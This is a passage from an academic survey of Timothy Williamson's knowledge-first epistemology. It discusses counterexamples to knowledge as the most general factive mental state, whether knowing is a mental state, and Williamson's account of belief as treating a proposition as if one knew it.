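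Williamson had already replied to cases of this type by distinguishing seeing that it is raining from seeing a situation in which it is raining. If Olga is playing chess, a visitor who has never heard of the game can see the situation she is in without seeing that she is playing chess. Williamson thinks misleading evidence can have the same effect as a missing concept. Someone who has good reason to think she is hallucinating looks at the rain and sees a rainy situation, but she does not see *that* it is raining, because she does not know that what she sees is such a situation. Similarly, on his view, a person who has been persuaded that she only imagined last week's rain may remember a rainy situation without remembering that it rained.

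Turri accepts the distinction but not Williamson's use of it. A small child can see that there is a peach on the table without having the concept of a situation, and adults who have the concept rarely think about whether they are seeing one. So seeing that something is so cannot require knowing that one sees a situation of a certain kind. Williamson could drop the talk of situations and say that the child only has to know that there is a peach on the table, but that is the claim in dispute. A defender can use his distinction to describe Turri's cases, but it gives an opponent little reason to describe them that way.

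In *Does Propositional Seeing Entail Propositional Knowledge?*, French tries to explain why seeing that something is so entails knowing it, using the way people use "see". A blind woman can truly say "I can see that Jane's argument is valid", meaning that she realises it is. Other uses involve eyesight. "Jane saw through the window that Peter had crossed safely" is fine, while "Jane saw through the window that Peter was right" is odd. French argues that even the visual use ascribes knowledge. On his account, "Jane can see that it is raining" is true if she knows that it is raining on the basis of something she sees, such as the rain itself, drops on the window, or John coming in drenched.

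The example of John is persuasive. Jane can see that it is raining without seeing any rain, so "sees that" does not simply report what is in front of her eyes. This also lets French say what seems obvious about Turri's cases, that Turri saw the longer line but did not see that it was longer. Turri could answer that "sees that" usually suggests knowledge because people usually know what they see. That answer works less well for the example of John, because it does not explain what Jane's seeing consists in when the rain is out of sight.

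But French's account is awkward for Williamson. If "see that" means roughly "know by sight", it looks analysable, and then it is not an operator. Williamson's gloss of "could feel" as knowing by touch raises the same question, although he calls it only a rough paraphrase. If every other candidate meant "know" plus a source, the third principle would hold, but only because "know" would be the only operator left.

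### Fake barns and other kinds of luck

Turri's third case is a driver who stops by chance in front of the only real barn among papier-mâché fakes. The driver believes that there is a barn there, so the problem of missing belief does not arise. Turri says that the driver sees that there is a barn but, on the usual view, does not know it. *Warum Wissen nicht der allgemeinste faktive mentale Zustand ist* ("Why knowledge is not the most general factive mental state", 2011) offers the general diagnosis that seeing and knowing exclude different kinds of luck.

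A defender can follow French, who agrees that the driver does not know that there is a barn but denies that he sees that there is one. Alternatively, the defender can say that the driver does know. Philosophers disagree about this, and Turri himself cites several who reject the usual verdict that the driver doesn't know. The case is therefore weaker evidence against Williamson's view than the lines or the rabbit, since it works only for readers who are confident both that the driver sees that there is a barn and that he doesn't know it.

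Turri recognises that the argument may end in a stalemate over intuitions, since his opponents may dispute his verdicts on the three cases. Ask Zaar (2021), in *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?*, examined recent attempts to find an operator that does not entail knowing and found them unconvincing. If French is right about "see", Zaar's assessment is fair for the perceptual cases.

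### States that are factive by accident

Another type of counterexample does not depend on perception. A state might guarantee truth for a reason unrelated to how well the person understands the facts. Suppose we introduce a verb for believing a necessary truth of mathematics. Someone who believes on a hunch that 1,009 is prime is in this state. She cannot be in it and be wrong, but only because the proposition itself could not have been false.

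This verb fails the test for an operator because it means "believe" together with a condition on what one believes. A successful counterexample must be a factive state that does not require knowledge and cannot be analysed in this way. Baron Reed, in *Accidentally Factive Mental States* (2005), and Ernest Sosa, in 2009, both proposed counterexamples. Ranaee, in *Non-Accidentally Factive Mental States* (2016), agrees with their conclusion but finds neither case persuasive, and traces both failures to a shared feature. Ranaee argues instead for a primitive mental state that is factive but does not entail knowledge. Cozzo, in *Is Knowledge the Most General Factive Stative Attitude?* (2011), also presents a counterexample.

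Williamson's critics disagree about which counterexample works, which counts slightly in his favour, though one successful counterexample would refute him. A critic who calls a proposed state primitive blocks the reply that it is a compound like "believes truly". But this also makes the state harder to identify, because the critic cannot say what it consists of and must find another way to convince us that people are ever in it.

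The German paper adds that a factive state more general than knowing is at least conceivable, and that Williamson's description is too thin to single out one state. The uniqueness proof partly answers this, because two different states cannot both be the most general. But the proof does not show that the most general factive state is knowing.

### Awareness as a rival

The most developed candidate for a more general state is awareness. Silva (2023), in *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge*, argues that knowing is one kind of awareness that something is so. Like knowing, awareness is factive, requires the relevant concepts, and does not require attention, since people remain aware of simple sums while they think about lunch. Silva also holds that whoever knows something is aware of it. "She knows that he arrived, but she's not aware that he arrived" sounds contradictory.

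The dispute is about the opposite direction, from awareness to knowledge. Silva gives a range of cases in which, he says, a person is aware of a fact and does not know it:

- Barney looks at a real barn in an area that has only real ones. He has been told that fakes are possible but very unlikely, and out of excessive caution he forms no belief.
- A careful reasoner correctly deduces a conclusion but does not believe it until she has checked her work three times.
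- A dental patient with a numb jaw opens her mouth when the dentist asks. She is aware that she is opening it, although she feels nothing. Silva takes this case from Christopher Peacocke.
- Zenen sees his housemate Craig at home and believes that Craig is there. Craig's identical twin, who visits once a year, has just arrived outside, and Zenen could easily have looked out of the window, taken the twin for Craig and concluded that Craig was not in the house.
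- A logician has expertly proved a theorem. People he has every reason to trust then give him strong but false evidence of a mistake, and he cannot shake off his belief.

These cases vary in strength. Barney's depends on the claim that he sees that there is a barn, which French would deny. Zenen's has much the same structure. The dental case does not rely on seeing, but it is hard to accept that the patient lacks the belief. Silva himself says that a person clearly lacks a belief if she has no disposition to assert the proposition, act on it or use it in deliberation. The patient has just opened her mouth on request, and if asked, she would presumably indicate that it was open. The careful reasoner may be aware only that the conclusion *seems* to follow. The logician's case is the hardest for Williamson, who would have to say either that the logician still knows the theorem although he ought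 to doubt it, or that he is no longer aware that it is true.

Cases of awareness without belief settle little by themselves, as Silva's change of mind shows. In *Beliefless Knowing* (2019), he assumed that awareness is knowledge, and concluded from such cases that people can know things they do not believe. He later gave up the assumption and treated awareness as a wider state than knowledge. Williamson could accept the earlier conclusion and keep his account of knowing, which makes no essential mention of belief, but he would lose his working hypothesis that whoever knows also believes. Ask Zaar also surveys attacks of this kind, which start from states that Williamson counts as knowing and argue that belief is missing, and finds them unconvincing too. The survey appeared two years before Silva's book, so it does not assess the book's arguments.

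Silva (2025) has since argued, in *The Ignorance Dilemma and Awareness-First Epistemology*, that a person can fail to know a fact without being ignorant of it, and that awareness explains the difference. Anyone who equates being ignorant of a fact with not knowing it will deny that such cases exist.

Grammar provides more neutral evidence. We can say that one person is more aware than another that time is short, but not that one person "knows more" than another that time is short. *Awareness by Degree* argues from this that awareness of facts comes in degrees, while the same tests suggest that knowledge does not. This makes it harder to treat "aware" and "know" as two words for one state. But it does not show that anyone is aware of something without knowing it, because even the lowest degree of awareness might require knowledge.

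### If one counterexample stands

If one of these cases succeeds and the third principle holds only for most operators, the uniqueness proof fails at its second step. "Schnow" is an operator, but it might be one of the exceptions, so we can no longer infer that whoever schnows something knows it. If Silva is right, "aware" fits the role, and the three principles are true once it replaces "know". Williamson allows that someone who denies that his principles describe our concept of knowing might still find the concept they describe more useful.

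A weaker version of the principle would preserve most of what Williamson wanted from it. Turri points out that people save for retirement because they want to retire comfortably, even though a few retire comfortably without saving. Similarly, knowledge could matter because minds almost never match the world in the relevant way without it. Silva also accepts that people who are aware of a fact normally know it.

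The arguments against defining knowledge do not rely on the third principle, so a counterexample to it would not affect them. The as-if account of belief does not rely on it either, because people could treat a proposition as if they knew it whether or not some other factive state was more general. But a counterexample would give the account a competitor, on which believing something is treating it as if one were aware of it.

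Poston (2025), reviewing Silva's book, notes that Silva also wants to define knowledge. Silva defines knowing something as believing it for sufficient reasons, in such a way that one could not easily have been wrong. But such a definition needs its own defence against the usual counterexamples.

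## Whether knowing is a state of mind or a state of mind plus the world

Williamson describes knowing as a mental state that guarantees truth. Most philosophers deny that there are such states, at least for ordinary facts about the world. On the common view, when Anna knows that it is raining, the mental part of her knowing is her belief, and the truth of that belief depends on the weather.

Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires belief can agree that knowing involves a state of mind. Williamson makes the stronger claim that, for any proposition p, there is a mental state that is necessary and sufficient for knowing p. Believing p is not sufficient, because people can believe p without knowing it.

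For Williamson, believing truly is not a mental state either, because only the believing is mental. The same is true of believing, while Rome burns, that it is raining. He uses an analogy with shapes to explain how knowing and believing can be mental states when believing truly, which lies between them, is not. Being a triangle and being an equilateral triangle are both geometrical properties. Being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye lies between the two, but it is not geometrical, because it depends on human eyesight.

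This comparison shows that the view is coherent, but not that it is true. To argue that it is true, Williamson relies on the likeness between factive attitudes and the standard examples of mental states. He says it would be strange if fearing were a mental state and regretting were not. He then considers three differences that might disqualify knowing as a mental state: people cannot always tell whether they know, knowing depends on their surroundings, and it may have no influence of its own on what they do. He admits that answering these objections would not rule out others.

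### Knowing without being able to tell

Some philosophers assume that people who are alert and have the right concepts can always find out whether they are in a given mental state. Williamson calls this assumption transparency. If it is true, knowing is not a mental state, as one of his examples shows. An assassin has just killed Abraham Lincoln, and a well-informed citizen has not yet heard the news. The citizen no longer knows that Lincoln is President, because it is no longer true. But he reasonably believes that he knows it, and reflection would not show him that he doesn't.

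Williamson accepts all this and rejects transparency, because it fails for hoping and believing too. Someone may feel indifferent about a match until his disappointment shows that he was hoping for a different result. A member of a religious sect may think he believes that the world will end next year, because the sect presses him to, but his refusal to cash in his pension suggests that he does not believe it.

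A critic might reply that people have to weigh evidence about the world to find out whether they know something, but not to find out whether they believe it. Williamson answers that they also have to weigh evidence to find out whether they believe it *rationally*, and he counts rational belief as a mental state. The critic could deny this and say that rational belief is a belief plus a verdict on that belief. Williamson's example of thinking clearly is harder to dismiss. Thinking clearly is surely a mental state, yet a woman who is convinced that she is thinking clearly may have to reconsider when she learns that someone has drugged her drink.

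These examples refute transparency, but they differ from the Lincoln case. The hope and the missing belief show up in the person's reactions, and the drug is acting on the woman's body, but nothing in the citizen's mind or body reflects what happened in the theatre.

Giving up transparency also weakens a familiar argument for scepticism. The sceptic says that a person with a true belief could have been in the same mental state if the belief had been false, and concludes that she does not know. If knowing is a mental state, the sceptic has shown only that she could not have told the two situations apart, and her mental state might still have been different.

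### Dependence on the surroundings

Internalists about the mind hold that a person's mental states depend only on what goes on inside that person. Knowledge clearly does not fit this view. But many philosophers had already rejected internalism for a different reason, concerning the content of people's thoughts, or what they believe.

Williamson illustrates the reason with an imagined world where tigers never evolved and another species that looks just like them took their place. People there call these animals "tigers". Someone in our world and someone in that world are exactly alike inside, and both truly say "There are tigers." The person in the other world cannot be expressing the belief that there are tigers, because that belief would be false there, and he has made no mistake. So the two people believe different things although they are alike inside. The view that this is possible is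 called externalism about content.

Williamson extends externalism from contents to attitudes. Two people who are internally alike may both believe that it is raining, while one of them knows it and the other is wrong. On his view, they have different attitudes to the same content.

Elizabeth Fricker objected in 2009 that a philosopher can accept externalism about content and still reject externalism about attitudes. Williamson concedes in his retrospective that neither implies the other, but he thinks there is no good reason to accept only one. People want to keep attitudes inside the head because they think that brain states alone cause behaviour, or that people have special access to their own minds. Those would also be reasons to keep contents inside the head, and anyone who accepts externalism about content has already decided that they are not good enough.

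This is a fair reply to someone who objects only on general internalist grounds. A more specific objection concerns how easily knowledge can come and go. Bricker (2023), in *Knowledge as a (Non-factive) Mental State*, uses a classification by Martin Smith to compare the ways a mental state could change without any change inside the person.

| What changes | Example | Speed | Requires contact with the thing | Common |
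|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of thoughts about natural kinds | A traveller settles on a planet where "water" is a different liquid | Slow | Yes | No |
| Content of thoughts that depend on shared language | Someone joins a community that uses "arthritis" for other ailments | Slow | Yes | Yes |
| Content of thoughts about "that banana" | Someone secretly swaps the banana | Fast | Yes | No |
| Whether a person perceives or only seems to | A hologram replaces a cube | Fast | Yes | No |
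| Whether a person knows | Lincoln dies | Fast | No | Yes |

When Lincoln died on 15 April 1865, everyone who had known that he was President stopped knowing it at once, however far away they were. If knowing is a mental state, all of them changed their state of mind at that moment. Bricker points out that nobody goes from hoping to fearing in this way. The change looks more like becoming an uncle when your sister gives birth abroad, and being an uncle is not a state of mind. Bricker treats this as a serious disadvantage of Williamson's view, though not a refutation, and that seems right. The tiger example makes the disadvantage easier to accept, but it involves no sudden change at a distance.

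### Knowledge without strict truth

The obvious explanation for these changes is that knowing is factive. If so, a philosopher could avoid them by relaxing the requirement of truth. Some philosophers would like to say, for example, that physicists know Newtonian mechanics, which is a very good approximation but not strictly true. Bricker takes three existing proposals for relaxing the requirement and asks how each would work if knowing were a mental state.

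One proposal is that what a person knows need only be very close to the truth. This makes no difference in the Lincoln case, because once he is dead it is not even nearly true that he is President.

Another proposal is that people know something if their idea of it is accurate enough for their purposes, as 3.14 is accurate enough for a schoolchild's sums about circles. A settler on a remote frontier might then go on knowing that Lincoln is President until news of Lincoln's death arrives, because the belief still serves him in conversation with his neighbours. But if a woman knows the door code for her office building and someone changes it while she is at home, her belief is no longer good enough to get her in, and she stops knowing the code at that moment.

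The most radical proposal comes from the sociology of knowledge, which counts as knowledge whatever a community accepts as knowledge. Lincoln's death would then make no immediate difference to what the settlers know. But if the news reached them at a town meeting while one settler was ill in bed, the others would stop believing that Lincoln is President. The community would no longer accept the belief, so the sick settler would stop knowing it without having heard the news.

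Bricker concludes that knowledge would depend strongly on the outside world even if it were not factive. Three proposals cannot prove this in general, and the result is not very surprising, since each replaces truth with some other relation to things outside the person. But it is hard to think of an alternative that avoids this dependence, because a state that depended only on what was inside someone would be hard to distinguish from confident belief.

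### The burglar who searches all night

The remaining objection is that knowledge has no effects of its own. Philosophers usually explain actions by beliefs and desires. A woman hurries to the shop because she wants bread and believes that the shop is about to shut, and she would hurry just the same if she were wrong. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, set out the reasoning behind this objection. The effects of any cause, mental or physical, depend on conditions where it acts. Whether a belief is true usually depends on conditions elsewhere, so knowledge seems to add nothing to belief that could cause someone to act.

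Williamson replies with an example that Logins quotes. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although staying so long risks discovery. A good explanation is that he knew when he entered that there was a diamond in the house. A worse explanation is that he had a true belief that there was one. He might have believed it only because someone told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably left. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house is not relying on a falsehood of this kind, so his belief is more likely to last.

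Some illustrative numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose that 100 burglars know that there is a diamond in the house, and another 100 believe it truly without knowing it. Of those who know, 95 keep their belief through the night. Of the others, only 50 do, because the rest discover that their information was wrong. A burglar who keeps the belief has a 90% chance of searching all night, and one who loses it has a 10% chance. The chance of an all-night search is then:

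- for a burglar who knows: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86
- for a burglar who believes truly without knowing: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

If a burglar is equally likely to be from either group and we learn only that he has a true belief, the chance is 68%. Learning that he knows raises it to 86%.

Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge can predict an action better than true belief does, but they think that a true belief that will survive scrutiny would predict it just as well. They discuss another of Williamson's examples, in which a visitor knocks at your door and you keep quiet. He will probably take offence if he knows that you are in, but if he merely believes it, he is more likely to decide that you are out. Magnus and Cohen say that his reaction depends on whether he has a true belief that will survive scrutiny. Such a belief may even predict his reaction better than knowledge, because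 people sometimes forget what they know or talk themselves out of it.

Jens Kipper argued along similar lines in 2018 that the best explanation of the burglar's search is that he kept believing all night that the diamond was there. The same illustrative numbers show why, if we assume, as in the table, that burglars who start out knowing and keep their belief also keep their knowledge, and that none of the others come to know.

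| Feature of the burglar | Chance of an all-night search if he has it | Chance if he lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| He knows when he enters | 86% | 50% |
| He knows all night | 90% | 48% |
| He believes all night | 90% | 10% |

Believing all night makes by far the biggest difference to how persistently a burglar searches, because burglars who keep a true belief without knowing search just as persistently as those who know.

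Logins replies that Williamson asked which features of the situation *when the burglar entered* led to the search. A state may last as long as an action without causing it, as digestion may during an afternoon walk. This comparison is weak, since what the burglar believes at two o'clock surely helps to cause what he does at three. Logins has a better point when he says that Kipper's argument would also rule out explaining the search by what the burglar believed or wanted when he entered, since we give explanations of that kind all the time.

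Against Magnus and Cohen, Logins presents a dilemma. If a belief that will survive scrutiny is just a stubborn belief, the description does not fit the many burglars who know about the diamond and are not stubborn. If it is a belief that would hold up whatever further inquiry revealed, it seems to be just knowledge. Magnus and Cohen can avoid the dilemma because they use the phrase for whatever present factors will make the belief last, which could be stubbornness in one person and good evidence in another. But then using the phrase implies that the burglar's belief will last without explaining why. Saying that he knew gives part of the reason, which is that his belief did not depend on a mistake he was likely to discover.

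So knowledge can be part of a good explanation, but the example does not show that we could never replace it. Williamson admits that he cannot prove that every substitute would fail, since there are infinitely many. Instead, he suggests taking each proposed substitute that differs from knowledge and looking for a variant of the burglar case in which the difference affects what the burglar does. But in some variants the substitute might predict the burglar's behavior better than knowledge does.

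Other objections involve burglars who behave the same way without knowing. Logins reports a 2007 case from Bernard Molyneux in which someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that it is there, but he searches as he would have anyway. Logins answers that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining all of them. In Bricker's version, which is harder to answer, someone removes the diamond during the search, and the burglar carries on exactly as before. He has stopped knowing that it is there, but this seems to make no difference to what he does.

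Williamson could point out that we usually want to explain what people do in the world, not just how their bodies move. Removing the diamond does affect whether the burglar steals it, but the diamond's absence explains his failure, and his loss of knowledge adds nothing to that explanation. Williamson already has a more modest reply, which is that what the burglar knew at the start can explain why he is still searching at dawn, even if his knowledge ended at midnight.

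Logins also tries to show that knowledge helps explain emotions as well as actions. Taking offence is not an action, and a visitor can hardly be angry *that* you are ignoring him unless you are at home. Knowledge might therefore be needed to explain his anger even if belief could explain everything he does. But Magnus and Cohen's alternative works here too, because a visitor who kept his true belief that you were home despite the silence would be just as angry.

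There is better evidence that people use judgements about what others know to *predict* behaviour. In an experiment by Turri that Logins describes, participants judged whether a woman called Laurie knew that Josh was in the apartment, whether she believed it, and whether she would say so. Their predictions of what she would say matched their judgements about her knowledge more closely than their judgements about her beliefs. By itself, the experiment shows only how people think about Laurie. Drawing a conclusion about knowledge itself requires a principle like the one Bricker defends in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, which allows inferences from how the brain represents knowledge to what knowledge is.

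### Splitting knowledge into an inside and an outside

If knowledge consisted of an internal part and an external part, one could say that the internal part did all the causal work. Williamson argues that it cannot be divided in this way. His argument uses the following definitions:

- A condition is *internal* if it depends only on what is inside a person, so that it holds for anyone exactly like that person on the inside.
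- A condition is *environmental* if it depends only on the person's surroundings.
- A condition is *composite* if it amounts to an internal condition and an environmental condition holding together.
- A condition is *prime* if it is not composite.

To show that knowing is prime, Williamson describes two situations in which a person knows something, then combines the person's internal state in one with the external circumstances of the other. The blog post *Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* (2006) quotes his example, in which Smith and Brown both tell you that an election was rigged.

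1. In one situation, Smith is trustworthy and you trust him. Brown is not trustworthy and you do not trust him. You know from Smith that the election was rigged.
2. In another, the two men have swapped roles. Brown is trustworthy and you trust him, while Smith is not trustworthy and you do not trust him. You know from Brown that the election was rigged.
3. Now combine your state of mind in the Smith situation with the surroundings in the Brown situation. You trust Smith, who is not trustworthy, and you distrust Brown, who is.
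4. Suppose that knowing were composite. Its internal part would hold in the mixed situation, because it holds in the Smith situation and you are the same inside. Its environmental part would hold too, because it holds in the Brown situation and the surroundings are the same.
5. You would therefore know, in the mixed situation, that the election was rigged. But you do not know it, because the only person you trust is unreliable.
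6. Knowing that the election was rigged is therefore prime.

*Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004), a set of lecture notes, explains why choosing different parts would not help. The strictest internal condition that every knower meets is being internally exactly like some knower. The strictest environmental condition that every knower meets is being in surroundings exactly like some knower's. In the mixed situation you meet both conditions and still do not know.

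The blog post objects that the mixed situation should include, as part of the surroundings, the fact that reliable testimony produced your belief in the Brown situation. But whether reliable testimony produced it depends partly on whom you trusted, which is a fact about you. So it is not environmental by Williamson's definition, and he is right to leave it out.

The objection does show that the argument rules out little. The condition that a key opens a lock is also prime in this sense, because key A opens lock A and key B opens lock B, but key A does not open lock B. Yet opening a lock involves only the shape of the key, the shape of the lock and the fit between them. Similarly, a philosopher can say that knowledge consists of something in the mind, something in the world and the right connection between them.

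Magnus and Cohen develop this objection for belief. Williamson uses a similar argument to claim that believing that tigers growl is prime too. On the theory that Magnus and Cohen consider, a person believes that tigers growl if some representation in her mind both plays the role of a belief and means that tigers growl. The role is internal and the meaning depends on the world, but one cannot vary them independently, because they belong to the same representation. Anthony Brueckner had made a similar point about knowledge in 2002. According to Magnus and Cohen, Williamson concedes that his argument does not work against such theories, but replies that they do not help his opponents unless the internal part can explain what people do.

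Ruben (2020), in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, connects Williamson's argument with the long search for sets of conditions equivalent to knowledge, free action, causation and justice. Primeness rules out only definitions that combine a purely internal condition with a purely environmental one. Most definitions of knowledge since Gettier have also included a connection between the two, so primeness alone would not end the search.

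Williamson also argues that nobody has managed to say what the internal part would be. You and I both believe that there are tigers, but our brains differ in countless ways, and it is unclear which inner feature we are supposed to share. A possible answer, raised in the lecture notes, is that the same mental state divides differently in different cases. Knowing from Smith could have one internal part and knowing from Brown another, so an internalist need not find anything common to both. Adam Leite rejects Williamson's arguments from unanalysability, from primeness and from the difficulty of specifying an internal part. He also thinks that examining the third argument points to a good argument that knowledge is *not* purely mental.

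A critic can also give up the assumption that a composite state would be useless in explanations. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) argues that knowing and remembering are composite but still have distinctive roles in causing behaviour. If that is right, the burglar's knowledge could explain his long search even on the common view. The causal argument would then answer an objection to Williamson's view but give no reason to prefer it.

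### Systems studied only from the inside

Suppose that robots can know things, and that two of them have identical circuits in identical states. They work in towns with the same layout, and each has stored a surveyor's report that the local bridge is open. Both reports are true, but one surveyor went to look and the other guessed. Plausibly, only the robot whose surveyor looked knows that its bridge is open, yet an engineer who examined only the circuits would find no difference between the two robots.

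The engineer could still find out where each robot stores the report and whether it uses the report to plan a route. To find out what the robots know, she would also have to check the bridges and the surveyors. If externalism about content is correct, she might even have to look outside the robots to find out which bridge each report is about.

The common view of knowledge has the same consequence, since it also requires truth and more than a lucky guess. But on the common view, the engineer may have found everything mental about the robots and missed only some facts about their surroundings, while on Williamson's view, the robots are in different mental states and inspecting their circuits could not reveal the difference. The same limit applies to inferring what a language model knows from its internal activity.

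## Defining belief as treating something as if one knew it

Even if knowledge cannot be defined in simpler terms, it could still help to define belief. Williamson looked for an account of belief that starts from knowledge and explains why people believe what they know, without making belief part of knowledge. He began with a simple definition and replaced it twice.

### Knowing or opining

On the simplest definition, a person believes something if she either knows it or *opines* it, where "opine" is a technical term for any case of believing without knowing. Either one is enough, so anyone who knows something also believes it.

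The model for this definition is a theory of perception that J. M. Hinton and Paul Snowdon developed and John McDowell extended to knowledge. On that theory, a traveller who seems to see an oasis is either seeing one or having an experience that he mistakes for seeing one, and the two need not share a common core. In his retrospective, Williamson finds a similar view of knowledge and opinion in Cook Wilson.

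The definition is useful only if someone could understand "opine" before understanding "believe". Williamson considers several ways of explaining the word, and none of them works:

- *To opine is to believe without knowing.* This uses the word that "opine" was supposed to help define.
- *To opine is to be of the opinion.* This is just another phrase for believing.
- *To opine is to be in a state that one cannot tell apart from knowing.* Someone who has never heard of quarks cannot tell her state apart from knowing that protons contain quarks, but she has no opinion about it.
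- *To opine is to have an attitude to the proposition that one cannot tell apart from knowing.* This excludes the person who has never heard of quarks. But it includes everyone who knows, since nobody can tell a thing apart from itself, so the words "knows or" become redundant.
- *To opine is to be under an illusion, or to be irrationally certain, and so on.* The list has no obvious end, and to continue it one has to realise that it is a list of ways to believe without knowing.

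A defender could stop trying to define the word "believe" and claim only that believing always consists in one of two states, knowing or merely believing. Williamson replies that merely believing is no more of a single state than believing is. Smith's well-supported belief about the man with ten coins and a gambler's groundless, false belief that his number will come up have little in common except that both are beliefs and neither is knowledge. Dividing belief into knowing and merely believing therefore doesn't explain what belief is, just as dividing animals into horses and all other animals doesn't explain what an animal is.

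Williamson gives up the either-or form of the definition but keeps the idea behind it, that knowing is not believing with something added.

### An attitude that might be knowledge

One of the failed explanations of "opine" works better as a definition of "believe". On this definition, a person believes a proposition if she has an attitude to it that, for all she knows, is knowing. This is easy to write in logical symbols. People who know something meet this condition, and so does the citizen who has not heard that Lincoln is dead.

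The definition might also explain why people cannot believe things at will, a problem David Hume noticed. Nobody can decide to know that the number of people in a stadium is even. If believing is being in a state that might be knowledge, deciding to believe something should be hard too. Williamson recalls suggesting something like this at a conference in 1990, after Jonathan Bennett argued that all existing explanations of why belief is involuntary fail. Bennett answered that he had done philosophy all his career without the concept of knowledge, and advised Williamson to do the same.

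Williamson gives two counterexamples. The first is a simple creature that wants there to be food nearby but has no concept of knowing. Its desire is an attitude to the proposition that food is present. Since the creature cannot think about knowing, it does not know that this attitude is not knowledge. For all it knows, its desire is knowledge, so the definition implies that it believes food is present whenever it wants food to be present.

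The other counterexample is a woman who takes a leap of faith. She believes that there is a god, but she knows that she does not know it. The definition requires that, for all she knows, her attitude might be knowledge, so it implies that she does not believe that there is a god.

The definition fails in both cases because it makes belief depend on what someone knows about her own attitudes, and the creature knows too little about them while the woman knows too much. One could restrict the definition to those who have the concept of knowing, but this would leave out animals and small children, and it would not solve the woman's case.

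### Relying on a proposition

Williamson's final proposal is that to believe a proposition is to treat it in ways similar to how people treat what they know. The most important similarity is relying on it as a premise in practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. Whether someone believes a proposition thus depends on what she does with it, whatever she knows about her attitude to it.

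This definition gives the right results in both cases. A creature that only wants food to be there does not act on the premise that it is there, so it does not believe it. The woman of faith prays and plans her life on the premise that there is a god, so she believes there is one. An examinee who gives the right date but thinks she is guessing is a borderline case of both knowing and believing, because she would hardly rely on the date for anything else.

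Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, restated the account so that to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as if one knew it. A woman can therefore believe that the shop shuts at six while she is asleep. Treating something as if one knew it need not involve reasoning in words, since animals and very small children also combine information to decide what to do. The disposition can be stronger or weaker, and may depend on what is at stake. A woman might rely on her memory that a cake contains no nuts when she eats it herself, but check the label before giving it to a guest with a nut allergy.

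John Hyman similarly defines believing something as being disposed to act, think or feel as one normally would if one knew it (quoted in Antognazza 2020, *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*). This definition covers more than practical reasoning. For example, a man who wrongly believes that his team has lost will feel miserable, even if he can do nothing about it. Hyman understands knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts. He denies that the concept of knowledge is basic among our concepts, so he does not put knowledge first in Williamson's sense.

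The two versions also differ in that Hyman compares a person with herself as she would be if she knew, while Williamson compares how she treats a proposition with how people in general treat what they know. This affects whether everyone who knows something believes it. If believing meant acting as you yourself would if you knew, anyone who knew something would trivially believe it. But a person might treat what she knows differently from most people, like a nervous man who knows that he has locked the door and goes back to check. Williamson allows that someone can know a thing and in a sense treat it as if she did not, so his wording does not guarantee that knowledge brings belief with it.

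### Why knowledge and not just truth

An older view, associated with R. B. Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus, holds that to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act as if it were true. This looks simpler because it does not mention knowledge, but it attributes beliefs to people who lack them. Suppose a woman is calmly cooking dinner with no idea whether gas is leaking under the floor. If gas were leaking unnoticed, she would cook just as calmly, so she is acting as she would if there were a leak, yet she does not believe there is one. She is not acting as if she *knew* of a leak, because then she would turn off the stove.

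A defender of the older view could say instead that believers act in ways that would suit their aims if the proposition were true. Cooking over a gas leak would not suit the woman's aims, so this gives the right result. But what would suit her aims also depends on other facts, which she may be wrong about. If she thinks opening a window makes a leak safe, she may open one and go on cooking. The defender therefore has to add that her other beliefs are also true, which uses the notion of belief again. Comparing her with someone who knows about the leak avoids this problem, at least for this example.

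### Botched knowing

If believing is treating something as if one knew it, then someone who believes a train time without knowing it is using it as people properly use what they know. Williamson concludes that knowledge sets the standard for belief. In what he calls a crude generalisation, he says that the further a person is from knowing something, the less appropriate it is for her to believe it. He therefore describes mere belief as botched knowing and says that belief aims at knowledge and not only at truth. Larry correctly believes that California's capital begins with "S", but only because he thinks it is San Francisco, so his belief meets the standard of truth but not the standard of knowledge.

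The as-if account does not establish this standard on its own. An actor treats a wooden sword as if it were steel, but that does not make it a botched steel sword. Williamson also needs to claim that relying on a proposition has a function, and that knowledge is what fulfils it. He says that people rely on what they know "for good functional reasons", and conjectures that nothing could have a mind without some capacity for knowledge. Someone who thinks that the function of belief is simply to be true could accept the as-if account but reject the standard.

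Antognazza rejects the idea that belief is botched knowing. She revives a tradition, which she traces through Plato and Aquinas, that understands knowing as a kind of seeing, in which nothing comes between the mind and what it knows. Believing is assenting to something without seeing it in this way. On this view, nobody can know and believe the same thing at the same time and in the same respect, and adding a further condition to a true, well-justified belief does not turn it into knowledge. Belief has its own role, which is to aim at truth where knowledge is out of reach.

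Her view fits some inquiries well. A historian who has only style to go on may have no hope of knowing who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, and it seems harsh to call her careful conclusion botched. Williamson could ask whether she believes that Defoe wrote it, or only that he probably did. If she relies only on the premise that he *probably* wrote it, she may know that premise. The woman of faith is a harder case for him, because she does rely on the premise that there is a god, although she knows that she cannot claim to know it. She isn't trying to know it, so Williamson has to say that her belief falls short of a standard that applies whether or not she is trying to meet it.

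### Which ways of treating a proposition count

Williamson does not say exactly how similar a believer's treatment of a proposition has to be to a knower's. A burglar who has been wrongly told that there is a diamond under the bed plans his night on the premise that there is a diamond in the house, as he would if he knew. But he would give up this premise if he found nothing under the bed, whereas a burglar who knew would not. He clearly believes that there is a diamond in the house, so a satisfactory account has to explain why the similarity matters and the difference doesn't. A test for beliefs in a language model would also need a way to decide which similarities and differences matter.

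Suppose that treating a proposition in just one of the ways one would if one knew it is enough for belief. Joan, a meteorologist, does not believe that the weather is dry, but she wants to calculate what would follow if it were. She therefore uses "it is not raining" as a premise, as she would if she knew it. The account would then imply that she believes that it is not raining. It would also imply that a logic student believes that it is raining when he assumes this to prove that if it is raining, then it is raining.

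Requiring *every* way to match is too strict, because the burglar would not count as believing that there is a diamond in the house. It is also too lenient, because a stone treats no proposition in any way and so would count as believing every proposition.

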